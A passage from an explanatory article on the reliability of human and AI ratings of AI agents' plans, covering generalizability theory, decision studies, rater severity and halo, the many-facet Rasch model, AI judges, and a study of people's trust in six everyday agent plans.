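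| Rater-by-framing | Some raters react more strongly to a framing, whatever the plan | The agent's explanation makes Marta more generous but not Owen | 0.02 |
| Residual | Everything else | Marta skims the last line of one plan | 0.30 |

The total is 1.07, so differences between plans make up 28% of the variance in single scores.

The residual mixes random noise with the three-way interaction between plan, rater and framing. Owen may object to one particular plan only when it comes as a numbered list, which is an interaction, or he may just have been careless. Researchers can separate the two only by repeating the measurement, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI, explains for a simpler design. Here the same person would have to score the same plan under the same framing twice, preferably after forgetting the first score. Repeating the ratings on another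 day would also add time as another facet.

### From components to coefficients

Suppose n_r raters score every plan under n_f framings, and the developer averages the scores for each plan. When the developer compares two plans, the raters' severity drops out, because it shifts both averages by the same amount. So do the framing effect and the rater-by-framing effect. The errors that remain are the ones that affect some plans more than others. Averaging n independent effects divides their variance by n, so the variance of these errors is

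σ²_δ = σ²_pr / n_r + σ²_pf / n_f + σ²_prf / (n_r × n_f)

This is the relative error variance. The generalizability coefficient compares it with the variance between plans:

Eρ² = σ²_p / (σ²_p + σ²_δ)

It is roughly the squared correlation between the averages that the developer observes and the plans' universe scores.

Sometimes the level of a score matters as well as the ranking, for instance if a developer rewards every plan that scores 4 or more. A strict panel would then fail plans that another panel would pass, so the shared shifts count as error too:

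σ²_Δ = σ²_δ + σ²_r / n_r + σ²_f / n_f + σ²_rf / (n_r × n_f)

Φ = σ²_p / (σ²_p + σ²_Δ)

The dependability coefficient, Φ, is never higher than the generalizability coefficient and can be much lower. In the four-plan example, one rater's scores have a generalizability coefficient of 0.57 and a dependability coefficient of 0.31, because Marta and Owen mostly agree on the order of the plans but differ in how generously they score them.

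Severity cancels out of a ranking only if the same people rate all the plans. If Owen scores one plan and Marta scores another, the difference between the scores includes the difference in their severity. With the invented variances, a single rating under one wording has a generalizability coefficient of 0.33 if one person rates every plan and about 0.29 if a different person rates each plan.

### Choosing how many raters and framings to use

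A decision study, or D study, puts the estimated components into these formulas to predict how reliable other designs would be. With one rater and one wording, the generalizability coefficient is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.30), or 0.33. With five raters and one wording, the plan-by-rater variance and the residual are each divided by five, and the coefficient rises to 0.60. The framings in the table differ only in their wording.

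| Design (invented variances) | Ratings per plan | Generalizability | Dependability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 rater, 1 wording | 1 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 5 raters, 1 wording | 5 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 10 raters, 1 wording | 10 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 5 raters, each using the same 2 wordings | 10 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 10 raters, 5 for each of 2 wordings | 10 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 10 raters, each with a different wording | 10 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
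| Unlimited raters, 1 wording | Unlimited | 0.75 | 0.67 |

With one wording, the generalizability coefficient cannot exceed 0.75, however many raters the developer adds. Extra raters shrink the plan-by-rater variance and the residual towards zero, but they don't reduce the plan-by-framing variance of 0.10, so the coefficient can only approach 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. Ten people split between two wordings reach that level.

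Four of the designs use ten ratings per plan. The easiest way to improve on ten identical forms is to give each rater a different wording, so that each extra rating helps average out differences between wordings as well as between raters. This also means nobody has to score the same plan twice, and they would probably remember their earlier answer if they did.

The spread-out design is best for collecting scores but bad for a G study. If Owen sees only one wording and Marta sees only another, nobody can tell whether a difference between their scores comes from the person or the wording. A developer could run a small G study in which everyone rates everything, then use the spread-out design for the main dataset.

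### When everyone answers the same question

Most agreement studies don't vary the wording at all. Suppose five people rate every plan with one form, and the developer calculates an ICC for their average that ignores differences in severity. Some plans happen to do well on this form in particular. All five people use it, so they agree about those plans, and the plan-by-framing variance counts as a real difference between plans:

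(0.30 + 0.10) / (0.30 + 0.10 + 0.20/5 + 0.30/5) = 0.80

The D study gave 0.60 for the same design. The developer couldn't discover this from the ratings, which contain no evidence about how any plan would have scored on another form. NCME notes that Brennan later called this kind of difficulty "the problem of one". When a study includes only one condition of a facet, researchers can't estimate that facet's variance, and their reliability figures are biased.

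The 0.80 figure is correct if the developer wants to make a claim only about how plans score on this form, which makes framing a fixed facet. If other forms would have been just as good, framing is a random facet and the correct figure is 0.60. *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory* (Huebner, Skar and Huang, 2025) works through the same choice for 419 school texts that two raters scored on eight scales, including organization, vocabulary and spelling. Treating the scales as fixed raises the coefficient, but the result then applies only to those eight scales, and another theory of writing might have produced different ones.

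For approval, it seems better to treat framing as random and accept the lower reliability estimate, even though a developer who plans to use one form throughout training could argue that the form is fixed. Users want plans that work, and a plan that people like only when the question is asked a certain way is no use to them.

In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) uses simulated data to illustrate how repeated ratings can overstate reliability when nothing else varies. In the simulation, AI models rate requests written by learners of English. When one model rates the requests five times with one prompt, alpha is between 0.91 and 0.94. If other prompts and models are treated as equally acceptable, the generalizability coefficient for a single rating is 0.74 and the dependability coefficient is 0.67. Five runs of one model with one prompt raise the generalizability coefficient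 only to 0.78, while four ratings spread over two models and two prompts raise it to 0.88.

Kishore adds that a new wording has to keep the meaning of the question. If it adds a criterion, it measures something different, and the method would then treat the difference in meaning as error. For example, "Would this plan lead to a good outcome?" and "Is this plan feasible?" are different questions, and the experts who compared research plans for Goel and colleagues favoured a different model on each question.

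### Comparing agents or scoring single plans

The coefficients also depend on the object of measurement. Here the object has been a plan, but in most educational uses of G theory it is a person who does several tasks. Brennan analyses a California science assessment in which students did five practical tasks, such as working out which materials conduct electricity. Three raters scored every student's work on every task from 0 to 4.

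| Component | Estimated variance |
|---|---|
| Person | 0.298 |
| Task | 0.092 |
| Rater | 0.003 |
| Person-by-task | 0.493 |
| Person-by-rater | 0.000 |
| Task-by-rater | 0.002 |
| Residual | 0.148 |

The person-by-task component is 0.493, nearly half the total variance, while the rater component is 0.003. Students who did well on one task often did badly on another, but the raters hardly differed in severity and ranked students alike. Adding tasks therefore raises reliability far more than adding raters. Five tasks with three raters give a generalizability coefficient of 0.73, while ten tasks with one rater give 0.82 with a third fewer ratings. Brennan describes this pattern as typical of such assessments.

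The same reasoning can apply to comparing whole agents. If a developer wants to know which of two agents plans better, each agent can write plans for a hundred tasks, so its luck with particular tasks mostly averages out.

Adding tasks doesn't remove every source of error. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied G theory to 22 agent benchmarks, using records of whether agents solved tasks rather than human ratings. An agent in these benchmarks combines a language model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its output into actions. The generalizability coefficient was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete systems, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for models alone. Some models do better with one scaffold than with another, which helps someone choosing a system to deploy but counts as error when comparing models. Because most benchmarks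 covered only two or three scaffolds, even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the coefficient for models by at most 0.097. The 0.75 limit for a single wording is the same kind of ceiling.

Approval during training is different because each reward goes to a single plan for a single task, so there are no other tasks to average over. Adding tasks produces more plans, but only one or a few raters score each plan.

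In the California data, one rater's score for one answer has a generalizability coefficient of 0.298 / (0.298 + 0.493 + 0.148), or 0.32, as a measure of the student's general ability in science. If the score is only meant to measure how good the student's answer to that task was, the person-by-task variance (0.493) is added to the numerator and the coefficient rises to 0.84, so most of the apparent unreliability came from the choice of task.

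There is little reason to expect a value of 0.84 for plans, though it would be excellent for approval. The California raters used a rubric to score finished work. Brennan attributes the small rater components to good rubrics and training, and cites 1912 and 1913 studies by Starch and Elliott in which grades for essays and geometry answers varied widely. People judging an untried plan have to forecast, and evidence from grant review suggests they disagree about much more than those science raters did.

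### What is known about ratings of plans?

There appears to be no published G study of human ratings of agent plans, with or without framing as a facet. A fully crossed study with fifty plans, ten raters and four wordings would need 2,000 ratings. In Si and colleagues' study of research proposals, each review took about half an hour and paid $25. At those rates, 2,000 ratings would take about 1,000 hours and cost $50,000. Everyday plans such as the flight booking should be much quicker to rate.

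Alongside their main tests, Si and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that can estimate several variances at once. It treated the source of the idea, human or AI, as a fixed effect and allowed for differences between topics, ideas and reviewers. They published the variances for ideas and reviewers but not the residual variance or the topic variance, which they describe as generally small, so the exact reliability of the ratings can't be calculated from the published results.

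A rough one is possible, because the study also reports the spread of individual reviews. For feasibility, the standard deviations in the three groups of proposals were 1.99, 1.88 and 1.63, which correspond to a total variance of about 3.40. The idea variance was 0.476, or 14% of that. The same calculation for the other scores gives these estimates:

| Score | Idea variance | Reviewer variance | Approximate reliability of one review |
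|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.412 | 0.803 | 0.14 |
| Excitement | 0.495 | 0.782 | 0.15 |
| Feasibility | 0.476 | 1.035 | 0.14 |
| Expected effectiveness | 0.200 | 0.469 | 0.08 |
| Overall | 0.262 | 1.071 | 0.08 |

The feasibility estimate is close to the value of about 0.1 found by splitting the reviewers into halves. The novelty estimate is lower than the half-split results suggested, perhaps because the mixed-effects model removes the average difference between human and AI ideas before estimating how much ideas vary. Expected effectiveness has one of the lowest values, although it is a direct forecast of how well the proposed method would perform. All of these estimates are imprecise. For example, the idea variance for expected effectiveness has a standard error of 0.151, so it could be close to zero.

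On every score, reviewers' severity varied more than the ideas did. Each reviewer read only two to seven proposals, so some proposals got stricter reviewers than others. If the same people had read every proposal, their severity would not have affected the ranking, and the reliability of one feasibility score would have been about 0.20. A reliability of 0.75 would then take about 12 reviewers per proposal, compared with about 18 when each proposal has different reviewers. Everybody used the same review form, so the calculation can't show how much of the variance between ideas depends on that form.

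The closest complete G study of human ratings of AI output is *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), in which eight AI systems summarized sentences in emoji and three fluent Bangla speakers rated how well the emoji captured the emotion. Each annotator rated all eight systems on the same 290 Bangla sentences, for a total of 6,960 ratings. Differences in the annotators' overall generosity accounted for 22.1% of the total sum of squares, and differences between systems for 0.7%. Removing one annotator at a time changed the top-ranked system in two of the three cases.

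This study compared systems, so the ratings covered many sentences, but the ranking was still unreliable because the annotators preferred different systems. One gave clearly higher scores to longer strings of emoji, while another showed no such preference, and rating more sentences would not have resolved that disagreement. Tests that ignored the choice of annotators found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of systems, but tests that treated the three annotators as a sample from a larger population found none.

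Sadab and Sakhawat report a generalizability coefficient of 0.336 and estimate that it would take 27 annotators to reach 0.8. Both figures look optimistic, because the mean square was 11.85 for systems and 20.25 for the system-by-annotator interaction. Subtracting the second from the first, as in the four-plan example, gives a negative estimate of the variance between systems. Analysts usually replace a negative estimate with zero, which would make the coefficient zero too.

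Rating emoji is a vaguer task than rating plans, and a panel of three people is very small, so the percentages probably don't apply to plans. But the study shows that thousands of ratings can contain almost no reliable information about which system is better.

### Limits of the method

A study with only a few raters gives a poor estimate of how much raters in general vary. With three raters, the estimate of rater variance depends on three levels of severity, one per rater. If severity follows a normal distribution and there is no other error, the 95% interval runs from about a quarter of the estimate to about 40 times it. With ten raters, the interval runs from about half the estimate to 3.3 times it. G studies often have fewer than ten raters. The essay-scoring study *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) had two human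 raters and 30 students.

Interactions with plans can be easier to estimate than differences in severity, since every plan adds evidence about the interactions. In Kishore's simulated data, the variance in severity between three AI models was 0.077 (interval 0.020 to 4.136), while the variance from the interaction between those models and the 120 responses was 0.154 (interval 0.126 to 0.191). The generalizability coefficient counts only interactions with plans as error, so it should be steadier than the dependability coefficient, as long as the raters in the study are typical.

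Estimates are also imprecise when there are few objects of measurement. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) used G theory on benchmark scores for five AI models and obtained a coefficient of 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. That interval is too wide to tell whether the ranking of the models is useless or very good. A D study built on such estimates is just as uncertain. In the invented example, the ceiling for a single wording is 0.75 if the plan-by-framing variance is 0.10, but it would be 0.94 if that variance were 0.02 and 0.50 if it were 0.30.

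The standard calculations also assume that the step from 1 to 2 on the rating scale is as large as the step from 4 to 5, which may not be how raters use it. The top of the scale can cause problems too. If Marta gives two plans a 5 and Owen gives them a 3 and a 4, they may agree about which is better, but Marta can't score the better one higher. The analysis would count this as an interaction between plan and rater. Researchers can instead use models designed for ordered categories, or for pass-or-fail results, as Hardy and colleagues did. Those models estimate reliability on an underlying continuous scale, so the coefficient doesn't describe the raw scores that a developer might use as rewards.

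Ratings from actual use are also rarely complete. Raters leave, some plans get more ratings than others, and people rate what they know about. The simple mean-square formulas require a balanced design. Mixed-effects models can handle gaps, and when Kishore deleted 3% of the simulated ratings at random, no variance estimate changed by more than 0.001. *Evaluating human scoring using generalizability theory* (Bimpeh, Pointer and colleagues, 2020) applies G theory to ratings from the routine monitoring of UK examiners, where some answers get two ratings and others get several.

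Missing ratings are harder to handle when they aren't missing at random. If Owen rates only travel plans and Marta rates only coding plans, low scores for travel could mean that Owen is strict or that the agent is bad at travel. Hardy and colleagues warn that statistical assumptions can produce an estimate here but can't replace the missing evidence. To separate the two explanations, some raters need to score both kinds of plan. For AI judges, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot study that includes the factors that will vary in real use, and the same advice makes sense for human raters.

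Even a large, balanced study can't detect a mistake that every rater makes. If all raters prefer longer plans under every framing, long plans get higher universe scores, which adds to the plan variance. Kishore built this bias into the simulated AI ratings, which rose 0.23 points more than the human ratings for each standard deviation of plan length. The universe-score variance was 1.089 for the AI ratings and 0.871 for the human ratings. Length accounted for part of the AI ratings' variance, so the bias made them look more reliable.

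## How much depends on who does the rating?

Owen gave the flight plan a 2 and Marta gave it a 5. He may generally rate more strictly than she does, or he may object to this plan in particular. A developer can estimate strictness and correct for it, but an objection is harder to handle because somebody has to decide whether it was right.

### Severity, centrality, halo and taste

Severity is a tendency to score everything lower than other raters do, and leniency is the opposite. Centrality is a tendency to keep to the middle of the scale. Taste is a liking or dislike for certain kinds of plan. In this invented example, each of the other raters differs from the neutral one in only one way.

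| Rater | Confirm the date, then book | Book the cheapest flights | Look for a train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Severe | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Central | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Fond of trains | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The severe rater ranks the plans in the same order as the neutral rater, with the same gaps between scores, so severity doesn't affect the comparison when one person rates both plans. When different people rate different plans, severity can hide a real difference. The severe rater gives confirming the date a 4 and the neutral rater gives the cheapest flights a 4, so the plans look equal even though both raters prefer confirming the date.

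A judge's severity also has little effect on the ranking when one AI judge scores everything. *IHBench* (2026) tests how voice agents recover from interruptions. One of its two judges passed roughly 6 to 10 percentage points more responses than the other, but they ranked the agents almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.95.

Centrality never reverses the order in which one rater ranks the plans, but it shrinks the gaps between scores and can create ties, like the one between the central rater's top two plans. A direct comparison would probably still show which of the two the rater prefers. In an average of several raters' scores, a central rater affects the ranking less than someone who uses the whole scale. A G study counts some of the centrality as a plan-by-rater interaction, because a central rater scores good plans lower and bad plans higher than other raters do.

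A rater's taste affects how they rank plans. A rater who likes trains ranks a plan to take the train above one with the cheapest flights, and would do the same in a direct comparison. Averaging over many raters reduces this effect only if their tastes differ.

Halo arises when a form has several questions. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, describes it as an overall impression that affects the sub-scores. If Owen is annoyed about the date, he may also mark the flight plan down on cost, although it finds the cheapest fare. His ranking of plans by cost is then wrong, even if his overall ranking is sound. The developer has paid for several scores but learned little more than a single score would have shown.

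The halo effect is hard to measure. Sunkavalli took trained human raters' sub-scores for school essays, removed the effects of essay quality and rater severity, and measured how strongly the remainders correlated. The human raters' correlations were 0.36 to 0.59 when the analysis included AI judges, but 0.00 to 0.26 when it didn't.

### A model that separates the rater from the plan

The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre set out in 1989, estimates plan quality and rater severity together. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use this version:

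log(P_nijk / P_nij(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − ρ_j − τ_jk

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that rater *j* gives plan *n* a score of *k* rather than *k* − 1 on criterion *i*. The right side has four terms:

- θ_n is the quality of the plan.
- δ_i is the difficulty of the criterion. Plans may find it harder to score well on feasibility than on clarity.
- ρ_j is the severity of the rater.
- τ_jk is a threshold, which shows how hard it is to get this rater to move from *k* − 1 to *k*.

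Suppose a plan has a quality of 1.5, the criterion has a difficulty of 0, and the threshold between a 3 and a 4 is 0.5 for both Marta and Owen. If Marta's severity is 0, her log-odds of choosing a 4 over a 3 are 1.0, so she picks the 4 about 73% of the time when deciding between the two. If Owen's severity is 1.5, his log-odds are −0.5 and he picks the 4 about 38% of the time. For a worse plan with a quality of 0.5, the log-odds drop by 1 for both raters, so severity cancels out of the comparison between the two plans, as it did in the table.

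The thresholds describe how a rater uses the scale. A rater whose thresholds are far apart gives middling scores to plans of very different quality, so Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measure centrality by the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds. One sentence in their paper describes the opposite relationship between spacing and centrality, but their results match this interpretation. Simpler versions of the model use the same thresholds for every rater and so correct only for severity.

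Thresholds should also rise with the score, because a plan should have to be better to earn a 5 than a 4. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, fitted a Rasch model to nine AI models' ratings of social media comments for signs of hate speech. The thresholds were out of order on the questions about violence, genocide and dehumanization, yet Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, was 0.758 for the violence question. Raters can therefore agree well on a scale whose steps don't work as intended.

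This model has no term for a rater's preference for certain kinds of plan. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that researchers usually assume a rater is equally severe towards everything, which may be unrealistic. If Marta is lenient only towards long plans, the model spreads some of that leniency over all her ratings and leaves the rest as unexplained error.

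### A ranking that changed after correction

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to ratings that OpenAI had collected for research on training summarization models with human feedback. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on factual accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The 6,312 ratings covered summaries from 19 sources. Most of the sources were AI models trained in different ways, but human writers wrote one set of summaries, and another consisted of the first three sentences of each article.

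There were 371 summaries with at least two raters. Weighted kappa was 0.50 for accuracy, 0.48 for coverage, 0.47 for overall quality and 0.31 for coherence. These values are low partly because most raters gave many 7s, which leaves little room for agreement beyond chance. On accuracy, two raters gave the same score 68.5% of the time.

Most raters were about average in severity, but three were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale.

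T5 had the highest raw average of the AI models, followed by a model trained on human-written news summaries and then one trained with human feedback. After the analysis adjusted for raters' severity and use of the scale, two models trained with human feedback ranked first and second, ahead of T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the change to the raters, because severe raters, including Rater 10, had scored the model that moved into first place.

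Rater effects may not explain the whole change in ranking. A related statistical model with no terms for raters had already moved the human-feedback model from third place to second among the AI models, so some of the shift came from replacing averages with a statistical scale. The researchers also fitted the model with rater terms separately for each source of summaries, because they could not estimate a single model that included the source. They therefore estimated each rater's severity separately for each source, and the 19 sets of results may not share one scale. Many summaries had only one rater, and there is no outside measure of quality to show which ranking is right.

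Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the work a proof of concept. It is good evidence that a ranking of systems can depend on how researchers treat the raters, but weaker evidence that the corrected ranking is the better one.

### How much overlap the raters need

The model can compare raters only if they score some of the same plans, since otherwise it can't distinguish a severe rater from a batch of bad plans. Raters don't all have to score the same plans, though. If Marta and Ines have some plans in common, and Ines and Owen have others, the model can use Ines's scores to place all three on one scale.

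Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per output, but add that repeated ratings are not enough. If five people share outputs only with one another, their severity can't be compared with anyone else's. The more overlap there is between raters, the less the estimates depend on one person's quirks. For approval, the simplest solution is probably to have every rater score a small common set of plans.

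Sunkavalli tested a similar remedy on 12 AI judges of Portuguese school essays. Without correction, their typical error against the human scores was 191 points on a 1,000-point scale. Subtracting each judge's average offset, estimated from 10 essays with human scores, reduced the error to 167, and using 100 essays reduced it to 160. Most of the error remained because the judges also disagreed with the human scores about particular essays, which a fixed correction can't fix.

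### Is disagreement error or a real difference?

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish treat disagreement as measurement error. In their view, inconsistent raters add random noise that hides real differences in quality, and habits such as scoring harshly add distortions that a statistical model can remove. They aim to recover the one score that the output deserves.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists agreed on a rubric and then scored 360 chat responses about mental health on eight factors. Their agreement was low, with ICCs of 0.09 to 0.30, much like those for single grant reviewers. The disagreement was systematic. In interviews, each psychiatrist described a coherent clinical philosophy, and these philosophies led them to score the same response differently. The paper calls such disagreement "contested signal" and argues that averaging erases it.

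Three psychiatrists are a small sample, and people can coherently explain scores that they would not repeat. The evidence would be stronger if each psychiatrist had scored the same responses again, without seeing the earlier scores, and reached the same verdicts. Raters can also disagree systematically because they use the scale differently. In *VetScore* (2026), veterinary students and practitioners rated how much harm a claim could do, and a Rasch analysis suggested that they differed mainly in this way, which a statistical model can correct without overruling anyone's values.

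Which view fits a plan rating depends on what the raters disagree about. Feasibility has a right answer, at least as a probability. If Marta thinks the booking will go through nine times in ten and Owen thinks it will fail nine times in ten, they can't both be right, and carrying out many similar plans would show who was closer. Disagreement about feasibility is therefore error, but averaging doesn't always correct it. If nine people give the flight plan a 5 and only Owen notices the date and gives it a 2, the average is still 4.7. Averaging works for independent slips, but it gives too little weight to a rater who knows something the others don't.

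Judging a plan's risk involves both facts and values. The chance that a non-refundable ticket goes to waste is a fact about the plan, but whether a 10% chance is acceptable depends on who is paying. A cautious rater and a bold one can agree on the odds and still give different scores, and the average of those scores may reflect a view that neither holds.

Goals fit the second view best. Marta and Owen might disagree about whether a cheap trip matters more than a short one without either being mistaken about the plan. But it's the user's trip, so the user can settle the question for this trip, and another user might settle it differently. More raters would only give the developer a better estimate of what raters like.

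If this division is right, raters should agree more about feasibility than about goals. The evidence is mixed. In *EO-Agents* (2026), two AI judges of research hypotheses agreed best on whether the work was tractable and only weakly on whether it was important (weighted kappa 0.14). Adding information about the available datasets raised the kappa for importance to 0.24, so even some of that disagreement came from missing facts. But the human reviewers in Si and colleagues' study agreed less about feasibility than about novelty, which may be because few people know the right answer to a feasibility question even when there is one.

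A developer could ask raters separate questions about a plan's chance of success and the harm if it fails, and leave the choice of goal to the user. Raters' overall impression of the plan would still influence both answers (the halo effect), although putting the questions on separate forms might help. When Sunkavalli had AI judges score each criterion in a separate request, their typical halo correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Nobody appears to have tried this with people rating plans.

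### Do AI raters help?

Using a single AI judge to score every plan removes differences in severity between raters. But the judge's biases then affect every score in the same direction, just as Owen's would if he rated the whole dataset alone. With several AI models, researchers can see how the models' ratings differ and average out some of the differences.

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* compared two trained human raters with seven AI models on two stories and two emails by each of 30 students of Chinese.

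| Measure | Human raters | AI raters |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizability coefficient, two raters and all four essays | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Reliability of one rating of one story | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Reliability of one rating of one email | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Variance in severity, stories | 0.091 | 0.036 |
| Variance that changes the order of students between raters, stories | 0.127 | 0.405 |

The values for a single essay are the closer comparison to approval, because each approval reward goes to one plan, and the human advantage is larger for those values. The AI raters differed less in severity than the human raters did, but much more in how they ordered the students. The last row adds the student-by-rater variance to the residual, so it combines differences in taste with random noise.

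The average rating from one person and two AI models was more reliable than the average from three AI models. On the emails, however, it was less reliable than the average from one person and one AI model, because the two AI models had two-thirds of the weight.

The AI raters in that study ranged from ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are old models now, but newer models do not necessarily score more alike. Sunkavalli's 12 judges included Claude Opus 4.6, and their average scores for the same 977 essays differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. Differences in overall severity accounted for 16.7% of the variance in scores, and further differences in how judges scored particular essays (the judge-by-essay interaction) accounted for 14.3%. On English essays, the judges' severity varied 8 to 15 times as much as that of two trained human raters. The AI raters of Chinese essays may have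 differed less because the researchers first gave them sample essays with scores, whereas Sunkavalli's judges had only a rubric.

Such differences matter most when the reward has a cutoff. With a pass mark of 600, one of the harshest judges failed essays that human scores would have passed, and these made up 56% of all essays. Correcting the judge's average offset reduced this to 10%, but it then passed another 16% that should have failed. Asking the same judge repeatedly made its scores more consistent but not more accurate.

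A rubric can also change which AI rater scores harshly. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, Baek, Hur and Kim (2026) had four AI models score diabetes treatment recommendations, which resemble plans because no patient had followed them. Without a patient-specific rubric, replacing one rater model with another raised scores by about 13 points out of 100, nearly as much as the 13.6 points that recommendations gained when the model writing them could consult reference documents.

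With the rubric, the most lenient rater became slightly harsher than the comparison model on most questions. A severity correction estimated on one form may therefore be wrong on another. The rubric also widened the gap between recommendations written with and without the documents by a factor of 1.8 to 5.1, partly because the documents helped the writing model cover the rubric's points. The study had no human raters, so it can't show which scores a doctor would have given.

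The evidence on plans is more favourable to AI raters. For *MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of operational planning, four experts graded the same 190 rubric items and split two against two on 26 of them. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, and pairwise kappas ranged from 0.30 to 0.60, with a mean of 0.43. An AI judge's mean kappa with the four experts was 0.40, so it agreed with them almost as much as they agreed with each other. However, the researchers had chosen the judge's instructions solely by how well it agreed with the experts on this sample.

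*The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025) reports a similar result for plans to analyse health data. An AI rater agreed with experts on 82.4% of rubric items, slightly more than the experts agreed with one another. The ICC was 0.838, but this was a consistency ICC, which is unaffected if one rater is harsher than another by a constant amount.

AI judges of plans may also be lenient. In *Idea2Plan* (2025), two people graded 30 research plans on yes-or-no items and agreed with a kappa of 0.768. Every AI judge tested on the same plans wrongly passed items more often than it wrongly failed them. This leniency would make plans more likely to be approved when approval requires passing a fixed number of items.

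An AI rater that behaves like one more expert is useful because it costs far less than a person. But it adds as much information as another expert only if its mistakes are independent of those made by the experts and by other AI raters. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, found some independence between people and AI judges in ratings of news summaries. They fitted a separate Rasch model to each group's scores and checked where the scores strayed furthest from the model's predictions. There was almost no relation between the cases that gave people trouble and those that gave AI judges trouble (rank correlation 0.09). This result is little evidence about whether AI judges share mistakes with one another.

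### Experts, crowd workers and robot ratings

No published study seems to compare experts with crowd workers as raters of agents' plans. The nearest evidence comes from ratings of agents' finished work. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, both non-experts and the two experts rated the lung-cancer analyses. The experts' ICC for quality was −0.15. The non-experts agreed moderately about perceived risk (ICC 0.45), but hardly at all about quality (0.11) or workflow (0.03). The sample was very small and the two groups' ICCs used different formulas, so the figures don't show which group is more reliable.

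Ratings of other AI output suggest that experts and crowd workers measure somewhat different things. Cong and colleagues analysed 1,600 summaries rated by three experts and five crowd workers. Quality estimates from the seven largest AI judges had a rank correlation of 0.41 with estimates from all eight people, but 0.69 with estimates from the experts alone. Crowd workers' ratings may be noisier, or experts and AI judges may share tastes that crowd workers lack.

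For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowd workers rated 900 chat responses. Agreement (alpha) between one worker and the mean of the others averaged 0.320, while agreement between an AI judge and the workers' mean was 0.583. When the researchers reviewed cases where the AI judge and the workers disagreed, they tended to side with the AI judge and suggested that the workers lacked knowledge or time. Crowd workers may have the same problem when they rate plans that need specialist knowledge.

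One public dataset of robot behaviour could be used to examine differences between raters directly. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, showed people short clips of two simulated robots, an arm reaching for a target and a one-legged hopper. Seven people rated up to 159 clips of the arm, and six rated up to 115 clips of the hopper. The paper gives no agreement statistic, but the released data has a separate file of ratings for each person.

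Participants chose their own scales, with 4 to 12 levels, so raw scores from different people would not be comparable. A researcher could instead compare how two people ranked the same clips, or fit a Rasch model with separate thresholds for each rater. Either method would remove most of the difference in how people use their scales, but the remaining differences would still mix taste with noise. Separating the two would require repeated ratings by the same person.

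The dataset also includes each clip's score under the simulator's own reward, and Kharyal and colleagues found that people often gave different ratings to clips with similar scores. But the raters had watched the robot move and been told what counted as good movement. Their agreement would show how similarly people judge behaviour they have seen, which is probably easier to judge than whether an untried plan will work.

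## How much depends on the task and on how the question is put?

Two raters who agree about plans for booking hotels may disagree about plans for filing tax returns. A rater may also score the same flight plan differently if the form shows a second plan beside it, or if the agent explains why it chose those flights. Scores can therefore vary with the task and how the question is presented, as well as with the rater, although fewer studies deliberately vary the task or presentation.

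### Agreement on six everyday plans

In the study that supplied the Amsterdam task, He et al. asked participants to answer yes or no to whether they trusted each plan to give a correct outcome, before the agent carried it out. In two of the study's four groups, with 127 people in total, nobody could edit the plans, so everyone judged the same six. The table combines those two groups, and its last column gives the chance that two randomly chosen people would give the same answer.

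| Task | Details in the request | Expert score for the plan | Said yes | Two people match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set and change alarms | 3 | 5 | 96% | 91% |
| Exchange currency | 4 | 2 | 84% | 74% |
| Book the Amsterdam flights | 6 | 5 | 85% | 75% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 6 | 3 | 84% | 73% |
| Book a television repair | 7 | 3 | 94% | 88% |
| Plan a week in Japan | 11 | 5 | 81% | 69% |

Agreement seems to vary a lot between tasks, but most people said yes to each plan, so chance accounts for nearly all of the agreement. These results imply a Fleiss' kappa of only about 0.02, which is lower than the estimates for research proposals. At that level, a developer would need more than a hundred people per plan to reach a reliability of 0.75. But six plans give only a very rough estimate, and yes-or-no answers don't show how sure people were. Some of the flaws were also easy to miss. In the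 currency plan, for example, one step combined two transactions, and the agent carried out only one of them.

People agreed least on the request with the most details, the Japan trip, and most on the one with the fewest. But agreement didn't fall steadily as the number of details rose, since the television repair had seven details and the second-highest agreement. All six tasks took more than ten steps, so we can't tell from this study whether people agree more about very short plans.

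The three plans that experts marked down were all for tasks that people considered risky. On average, 87% of participants said yes to these flawed plans, the same share as for the three good ones, even though caution should have made them doubt the flawed plans more. Across all four groups, people's trust in a plan correlated at 0.056 with its quality and −0.293 with how risky they found the task. Their answers seem to have depended more on the task than on the plan.

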